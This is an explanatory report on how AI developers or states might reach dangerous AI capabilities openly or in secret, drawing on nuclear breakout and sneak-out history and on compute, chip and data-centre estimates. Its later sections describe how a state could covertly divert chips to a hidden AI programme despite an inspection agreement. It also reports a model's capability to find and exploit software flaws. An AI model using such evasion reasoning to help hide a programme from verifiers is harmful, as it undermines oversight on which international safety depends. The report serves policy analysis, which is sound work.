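# How AI Developers Might Reach Dangerous Capabilities, and Whether Others Could Tell

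## Background: what AI development needs and how its routes differ

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write and run software, work through mathematical problems and increasingly carry out long tasks with little human help. Few organisations can build them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's inputs, counted five leading developers by computing power in late 2025.

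Governments and researchers worry that AI systems might gain *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could cause mass harm or upset the balance of power between states. Examples include advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons, and automated AI research. A developer might reach such a capability publicly or without any outsider knowing. How much outsiders could tell depends on what physical resources the work needs, such as data centres, and on whether they can observe the finished capability.

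### Four uses of computing power

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Training* sets the weights. The developer feeds the network a huge body of text and other material, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. *Compute* is the processing power used for these calculations and for testing and running the model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, states that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010.

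Developers then usually train the model further by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error. The model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. Successful attempts score higher, and the developer adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Producing the attempts and learning from them both take compute. In an early landmark, a network learned to play Atari games from the raw screen image, with no examples of human play. Pruet and colleagues conclude from results like this that deep learning will succeed wherever success is measurable, given enough compute and data. This is a strong claim from people with a stake in it, but it fairly describes what the leading developers are betting on.

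Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments (many of them small trial runs that show how a large one will behave), synthetic data, which is training material that models produce, and basic research. The estimate is rough, because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of what each released model cost to train, and it covers one company in one year. But the total is ten times the cost of the final runs, so even a large error would leave them a minority of the spending. This suggests that anyone who watches only for giant training runs will miss most of the work.

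Running a finished model also takes compute for every answer it gives. In autumn 2024, developers began letting models reason at length before replying, and results on many hard problems immediately improved sharply. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to say what a model can do, because a model that fails a task at low effort may succeed when allowed to reason for longer. Some of this compute goes to *internal deployment*, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. From outside the building, chips used this way look the same as chips serving customers.

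### Counting compute

Analysts measure computation in FLOP and hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second at the precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of them into the number of H100s with the same performance. For example, 4,000 chips that each run 2.5 times as fast as an H100 equal 10,000 H100e.

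Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100e for 100 days, and the chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed, because they spend the remaining time waiting for data or for each other. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With a tenth of the hardware, the same run would take 1,000 days. Total FLOP measures how much work went into a model, while H100e measures how fast its owner could do that work. A developer with less hardware can reach the same total FLOP by training for longer. This is one reason why a *compute threshold*, the amount of compute above which an agreement would forbid or regulate an activity, is harder to define than it sounds.

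### What a programme consumes, and the traces it leaves

Chips are the easiest input to count because a few firms design the advanced ones and sell them in bulk. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a database of chip sales estimated from financial reports and company disclosures. Customs records and satellite images of data centres provide further evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found mismatches in customs records that look like smuggling.

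The chips need a great deal of electricity in one place, which requires power connections, cooling equipment and building permits. Epoch AI uses permit data to follow the construction of large sites. Companies sometimes publish their power capacity themselves. OpenAI disclosed the total for its data centres, and Epoch AI converted it into the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips.

Knowing that AI hardware exists is not enough to show what it is used for. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Knowing who owns the hardware may not show who uses it either. OpenAI owned hardly any AI hardware in 2024 and rented what it used, while SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI.

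Data is harder to trace. A developer that collects text from the web appears in the logs of the sites it visits, and one that licenses archives or hires experts to write examples signs contracts with outside parties. But data that a model generates inside the developer's own data centre need not leave any trace outside it.

AI researchers are scarce. They publish, change employers and answer job advertisements, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Money is easier to follow in some places than others. Epoch AI calculated from projections reported by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 came to about $9.7 billion. About $4.1 billion of that was for research and training compute, $2.7 billion was for compute to serve customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion or so was for staff and everything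 else. These sums are growing fast. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

Much of this evidence exists because the developers are businesses. They openly raise capital, seek customers and recruit staff, and some report to shareholders. A government programme with a secret budget has much less reason to do any of this, though it still needs the chips and the power.

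### Breakout and sneak-out

The terms for dashing or creeping towards a forbidden weapon come from nuclear arms control, especially the case of Iran. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors typically need 4 to 5 per cent, and bombs need around 90 per cent. Uranium is usually enriched to these levels by spinning it as a gas through long chains of centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check what the plants produce.

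*How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (Samore, 2022) distinguishes three ways of cheating or edging past such a system. In a *breakout*, Iran would make weapons-grade uranium as fast as it could at plants it had declared to inspectors, hoping to finish before anyone intervened. In a *sneak-out*, it would make the uranium at secret plants. In a *creep-out*, it would openly expand its declared plants in steps too small to provoke a strong response. The AI equivalent of a breakout is a fast, visible dash to a prohibited capability at declared facilities, and the equivalent of a sneak-out is slow progress towards one at undeclared facilities. A *declared data centre* is one whose existence and contents the owner's state has reported to the other parties to an agreement.

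Analysts can quantify the danger of breakout by estimating breakout time, which is how long a state would need, once it started, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Samore puts that amount at 25 kilograms. Breakout time depends mainly on the combined capacity of the centrifuges and on how enriched the starting material already is. According to Samore, Iran's breakout time was one or two months before the 2015 nuclear deal, about a year under the deal, and probably a few weeks by 2022.

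Sneak-out has more historical precedent. Iran bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan and experimented with it without telling the IAEA. In 2002 an exiled opposition group published details of a large enrichment plant that Iran was building in secret at Natanz. Iran let inspectors in, but then built a second secret plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It declared Fordow only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies had already found it and were about to reveal it.

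Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, thinks this pattern is general. The IAEA had by then found six states (Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria) in violation of their commitments. All six had hidden activities they should have reported, and none had openly seized declared material. He argues that inspectors are very good at monitoring what they know about, so a state that wants to cheat has reason to do it elsewhere. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, US intelligence also judged secret plants the more likely path for Iran.

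Acton's six cases include only violators who were detected, so they are better evidence of what cheats try than of how often they escape detection. Samore is more sceptical than Acton that sneak-out can stay hidden. Leaks and espionage had repeatedly exposed Iran's secret work, and Samore expected Iran to prefer creeping. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of inspection more broadly. The older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb in spite of them. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger rules that followed.

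Those rules depend on inspectors having access, because a declaration they can't check is worth very little. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, and out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the IAEA as saying it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

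### Narang's four strategies

Breakout and sneak-out describe ways to get around an inspection system. The political scientist Vipin Narang studied the broader question of how states pursue nuclear weapons, while most scholars had asked why. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) sets out four strategies, and his book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) develops them into a theory.

*Hedging* means developing the ability to build a nuclear bomb but stopping before building one, as Japan and Sweden did. *Sprinting* means building the bomb openly and as fast as possible, which a state can do if it is too strong for others to stop. *Sheltered pursuit* is the strategy of a weaker state whose powerful patron tolerates its program, as the United States tolerated Pakistan's while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. *Hiding* means building the bomb in secret, the option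 left to a state that has no patron and could not survive being caught.

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of the book, describes the sequence of conditions that leads a state to a particular proliferation strategy. A state that faces no acute threat hedges in one way. A threatened state with a formal security guarantee from a great power hedges in another, and a threatened state without a guarantee hedges in a third if its politicians disagree about whether they want the weapon. Only a threatened, unprotected and politically united state actively pursues the bomb, and whether it sprints, shelters or hides depends on who could stop it and whether they would.

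MIT News reports that 19 countries have tried to develop nuclear weapons and ten have succeeded: six sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India), three that had shelter (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa. Another review, Switzer's *Seeking The Bomb* (2024), reports that ten states tried hiding and only South Africa succeeded. The cases show a narrower margin for detectors than that rate suggests. According to Narang, Syria's hidden reactor was within weeks of completion when Israel bombed it in 2007.

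Narang says his model predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases. Switzer considers it a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable model, partly because a signed guarantee matters less than whether the state believes in it. Shaw adds that a study of states that considered the bomb cannot explain why many others never did. The idea that applies most readily to AI is that a state's choice between openness and secrecy depends on what it expects others to do if they find out, and neither objection affects that idea.

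### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI has no equivalent to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. A country's nuclear breakout time can be calculated because a bomb is known to need 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a system that can cripple a power grid, and the number falls as methods improve. Chips are the nearest substitute for fissile material, because they are specialised and countable and advanced development uses thousands of them. Baker bases a cautiously hopeful case for AI verification on these features. But training a dangerous model doesn't use up a chip or leave an outward mark on it.

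The product also differs, because a finished AI model is a file. Anyone who copies it has the complete model and needs only enough hardware to run it. Iran, by contrast, got blueprints and working centrifuges from Pakistan and then spent many years learning to enrich uranium with them.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how closely it is tied to commerce. Nuclear weapons work occupies a narrow niche, with infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often identical in function, so inspecting one means prying into the other. A data centre full of advanced chips is an ordinary investment, so it attracts less suspicion than a cascade of centrifuges under a mountain.

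Finally, no single test shows that an AI developer has succeeded. An international network of some 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear explosions, but AI development has no comparable event to detect. Developers measure a system's abilities with many imperfect tests, the results vary with how much reasoning someone pays for, and some abilities may remain undiscovered. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in this long, ambiguous period, when rivals must guess at each other's progress and may guess wrong.

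### Two questions, four routes

Nuclear verification depends mostly on whether outsiders can find the facility, because a secret enrichment plant has an obvious purpose. For AI, it matters both whether outsiders can see the hardware and whether they can see what the system can do. The grid below is this report's own ordering, with each route placed by its typical case.

| | Outsiders can see what the system can do | Outsiders cannot see what the system can do |
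|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can see the hardware** | Race to scale | Undisclosed capability |
| **Outsiders cannot readily see the hardware** | Catch-up | Hidden programme |

In a *race to scale*, developers openly compete by building larger clusters of chips and training larger models, and they release or at least advertise the results. They clearly resemble Narang's sprinters. An *undisclosed capability* is an ability that a known developer's system has before outsiders learn of it. Outsiders know where the data centres are but not what is running inside them. This route has no close nuclear counterpart, although a hedger that keeps its intentions vague is somewhat similar.

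A *hidden programme* is an AI project whose hardware or existence a state conceals from other states. The analogy with hiding and sneak-out fits this route best. *Catch-up* means reaching an existing level of capability later and with less compute, through better methods, copying or theft. Copying includes *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is catching up may own too little hardware to stand out among ordinary businesses, but if it publishes its model, anyone can find out what the model does.

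How much outsiders can see is a matter of degree in all four boxes. An intelligence agency sees more than a newspaper reader does, and a cluster that is invisible in March may appear on a satellite image by June. Developers can also move between boxes. A company that has raced in public for years can keep its next model to itself, so that outsiders still see the hardware but no longer the capability. A catch-up developer that steals a model and tells nobody has moved towards the hidden programme.

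Nuclear programmes have shifted in the same way. Narang credits the 2015 deal with pushing Iran back from hiding to hedging, a rare achievement that did not outlast the deal. Nuclear programmes can also mix methods. The Washington Institute warned that an Iranian sneak-out could start with low-enriched uranium made in a known plant and finish in a small undeclared one. An AI programme could likewise do most of its work openly and hide only the last, decisive part.

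## The view that dangerous capabilities come first from a visible race to scale

The simplest expectation is that dangerous capabilities will come from the companies that already lead the field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe several “AI Manhattan Projects” already under way, paid for by some of the world's most powerful corporations. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The Manhattan Project comparison is a little odd, because the original was secret and today's developers announce their data centres in press releases. That openness matters to the argument, which runs as follows:

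1. AI systems become more capable when developers use more compute.
2. A few companies have far more compute than any other AI developer.
3. Those companies have to build in the open, because they need investors, electricity and customers.
4. So the first systems with dangerous capabilities will come from programmes that everyone can already see.

### More compute has meant more capable models

Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). The total increase is roughly ten-thousandfold. Developers achieved it by running more chips at once, switching to faster chips and training for longer. The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10²⁶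 FLOP. That run would have taken about four years on 10,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed.

To compare the models themselves, Epoch AI combines their scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first reasoning models, which are built to reason at length, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 the following April. The uncertainty on each score is a few points, so the difference is real. Every model that held the record between those two dates came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

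Two curves that rise together are weak evidence that one drives the other. A better test is to compare developers who work at the same time but with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the leading American companies with their poorer rivals in this way. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. The essay concludes that cleverness probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap.

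A developer with more compute can test more new ideas, because researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. Scarcity might also make researchers inventive, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has produced some well-known methods for saving compute. But some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The essay's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with size, and reasoning models. Rich developers can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

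Copying a leader's methods or training on its outputs narrows the gap, perhaps several-fold, but a developer that does only this will reach new capabilities after the leader. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the conclusion. Still, it makes a good case that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to reach a new general capability before them. The case is weaker for narrow abilities, which might include some dangerous ones, because the essay finds that much larger reductions in compute are possible for them.

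### A few companies hold much of the compute

Epoch AI estimated how much hardware five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
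| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is unusually well founded, because OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17 times over those two years, faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their hardware between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

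The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at that time, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. On that assumption, the five had under 40 per cent of the total. This is consistent with the claim that they have far more than any rival developer, because the rest is split among smaller AI companies, image and video models, biology and recommendation systems.

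The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute may soon grow. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and keep growing at those relative rates. Their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five.

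Governments used to have a much larger part in building AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of these machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, using data mostly from company announcements, published rankings and records of notable AI models. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Over the same period companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China 15 per cent.

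Pilz and colleagues fitted growth trends to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, with added chips and better chips contributing equally in proportional terms. Hardware costs and power needs both roughly doubled each year. Colossus needed about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power.

Several sites have since outgrown it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed these as the three largest in November:

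- New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts, slightly more than the average demand of the city of San Diego

Colossus 2 ranks first in computing power, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Estimates like this fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the ranking could easily be wrong. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

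Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up 84 per cent on the year before, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Not all of this money goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that annual spending on AI chips and data centres alone will approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 per cent of the US economy, compared with the 0.4 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. Few governments could match current spending openly, and it is hard to imagine one doing so from a secret budget.

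Epoch AI produced most of the numbers above, and its staff co-wrote the supercomputer study, so these estimates are not independent of one another. But the company disclosures and capital spending figures come from other sources, and they also show very rapid growth at a small number of firms.

### Why the companies build in the open

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents showed investors what each had spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these documents to calculate that MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over about a year. Outsiders had not been able to determine these figures before. Denain and Wu expect similar disclosures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares to the public.

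The need for electricity also exposes a developer, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, noticed that xAI had installed the gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. A rival government with its own satellites should see at least as much as Epoch AI does, and would have up to two years' notice of a new site.

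Developers also need to sell what they make. OpenAI serves around a billion people. On 17 November 2026 it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that outside programmers can use Astra for $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send it and $40 per million it generates. At that price, a foreign intelligence agency can test the public version of Astra as easily as a customer can.

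All this makes it hard for a leading company to hide its growth, but it is weaker evidence that everyone can see the whole programme. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and 404 Media quotes a similar figure, 15 per cent, for Epoch AI's map in November 2025. Much of the missing hardware is probably in small, ordinary sites. But Pilz and colleagues' dataset also includes only about half of the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs, where one would expect coverage to be best.

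Who is using a site can also be secret, because developers that rent their hardware don't always say which buildings a deal covers. The user can also change while the building stays the same. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole of its original Colossus data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, so an earlier estimate that counted those chips as part of Musk's AI programme would soon have been out of date.

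### The first crossing of a stated danger level

So far the public record fits the view, although the record is short. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026, meets this threshold. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so.

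OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that limit the released product. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. On ExploitGym, a second test of the same skill, Astra scored 42.4 per cent. Neither test requires a model to find new flaws, so other results bear more directly on the Critical level. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. In tests led by outside and internal experts, it also found new flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run code outside the barrier that normally confines web pages.

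Astra came from OpenAI, which had the highest median estimate of compute of any developer at the end of 2025 and announced the result itself. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. Developers that let anyone download their models' weights lag behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these models at cyber tasks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier, well before Astra's release.

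This is roughly what one would expect if large, visible developers reach dangerous capabilities first. But it is one company's judgement of one kind of danger, against a standard the company wrote. The public record also contains only cases that came to light, like the list of states that inspectors have caught breaking nuclear commitments. If another developer had a model as capable as Astra in the summer of 2026 and kept quiet, the record would look the same. OpenAI itself knew about Astra's abilities before anyone outside the company did.

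The gap of six or seven months supports the claim about who comes first, but it also means that a government concentrating only on the leaders would have little time before anyone with enough hardware could run a model with a similar ability.

### GPT-5 and the trouble with training runs

The best evidence against the view comes from OpenAI's models. Each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its initial training would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier. It was still better than GPT-4.5 at coding and many other useful tasks.

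Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers found better ways to teach models to reason during post-training, which cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. For example, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train might now cost $20 million and $2 million. The real saving varies a lot between tasks, and Epoch AI calls its number a rough estimate.

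OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the spare compute for experiments, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't reliably produce the best models. So the sharp rise in the capabilities index after September 2024 came while leading developers were fairly restrained in the size of their final runs. Someone who judged danger only by the size of the training run would have underestimated GPT-5.

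Epoch AI replies that the comparison should include the compute used for experiments as well as the final run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Both figures are rough, but the increase holds under different accounting assumptions. Denain and Wu's comparison also supports this view, since final training runs accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was also low at two much smaller companies, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax.

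Their method shows how rough such numbers are. They divided the FLOP for each published model by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At those prices, running 10,000 chips for 100 days costs between $36 million and $72 million. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost.

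This reply works, but it changes what outsiders need to watch. The claim is now that more capable models come from developers with more compute for every stage of research, rather than from bigger training runs. Satellite images can show that a company's hardware has tripled, but not what share of it goes to research. At OpenAI in 2025, that share was roughly half.

Epoch AI also predicted that post-training could not keep growing so quickly for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. No public estimate settles whether GPT-6 Astra did. In May 2026 Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025, so the fivefold annual trend may not describe the models that matter most now. It also isn't obvious whether a model's total training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its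 training material.

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute its user pays for, and the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. The two models were released less than three months apart. This fits a pattern in which a company with a lot of compute reaches an ability first, at high cost, and others can afford it soon afterwards.

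Compute is a poor guide to which of the leading developers is ahead. SpaceXAI had the least total compute of the five but carried out the largest known training run, and Epoch AI suspects that its Grok models were inefficient for their size. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged its models to be behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's at long coding tasks. The evidence supports only the claim that a developer needs an enormous amount of compute to compete for first place. Among the few that have enough, the order depends on other things, such as research choices and how each company uses its hardware.

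Finally, the race may not stay this visible, because the building boom can't continue at its present rate for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would at that point require investment to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which the economy could support only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Developers can also train models for longer, but Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Power is another constraint, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers may respond by spreading one training run across several sites. If construction slows, developers can still improve their models on the hardware they already have, so outsiders could see fewer new buildings while capabilities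 continued to rise.

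## The view that a state could build capability slowly and in secret

Companies compete in the open because they need investors, customers and a great deal of electricity. A state needs the electricity too, but it can fund a programme from taxes and keep the results secret. People who worry about a hidden programme mostly fear that it would continue after everyone else had agreed to slow down, and could then overtake the rest even if it started several years behind. They mostly don't expect it to beat the leading companies otherwise.

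### Why a state might choose secrecy

The Chinese government has unusual power over the companies it would need for a secret AI program. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Communist Party under Xi Jinping has sought tighter top-down control of innovation, and China is developing AI for both military uses and economic growth. In 2026 the authorities blocked an American purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. They didn't say which law the deal broke. Ian Williams, writing in The Spectator, took this as a warning to other start-ups not to move their technology abroad. A government that can stop such a sale can probably also ask a company for engineers or chips and expect it to keep quiet.

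A state can also take longer than a company, because a hidden programme has no customers or investors to lose by falling two years behind its competitors.

Neither China nor the United States currently has much reason to hide a whole programme, though. No agreement forbids frontier AI development, and neither country has tried to stop the other's by force. People already hide things that rules do forbid. American export controls bar the sale of many advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. This fits Narang's account of nuclear weapons, in which states hide a programme when they expect others to stop it.

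An agreement to limit AI would therefore increase the motive to develop it in secret. If every open programme stops at the agreed limit, whoever secretly goes a little above it has the most capable system in the world.

Fear of sabotage could have the same effect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes what a secure, state-backed American effort would need, including a new data centre and offensive operations to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. The study neither recommends nor opposes such an effort, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, but a Chinese official who read it would still have good reason to keep Chinese sites secret. American officials have a similar fear, because many critical data centre parts come mostly or only from China.

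The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US-China commission, which advises Congress, made a “Manhattan Project-like program” its top recommendation in 2024. The program would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A programme that Congress debates and funds in public would not be secret, but the proposal gives China grounds to suspect that a secret one might also exist.

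### The AI 2040 model

*Covert AI Projects* gives the fullest public estimate of what a hidden programme could achieve. It is a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by six researchers at or working with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Their main proposal, Plan A, is to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

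Plan A is a recommendation, and its authors put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 per cent, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). However, the behaviour of other countries is meant to be realistic. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while China cheats whenever it has an incentive to.

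In the story, the two governments agree in 2029 to pause training, count the world's AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. The supplement supposes that China sees this coming and starts diverting chips a year earlier. It then estimates how much hardware China could set aside on three conditions:

- China runs the diversion competently.
- The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
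- The United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The main figures are easy to confuse, because some describe the model's estimate and others describe one version of the story.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| World's AI compute at the start of 2029 in the scenario | about 200 million H100e |
| Share that China could divert (80% interval) | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| The same interval in hardware, calculated from the two rows above | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e |
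| Median size of the hidden programme, before allowing for detection | about 1.5 million H100e |
| Size assumed in one branch of the story | about 500,000 H100e |

The top of the interval is fourteen times the bottom, and the paper gives a one in five chance that the truth lies outside it. The third condition also matters, because American intelligence might strongly suspect a diversion without having unambiguous evidence of it, and suspicion alone could be enough to break an agreement.

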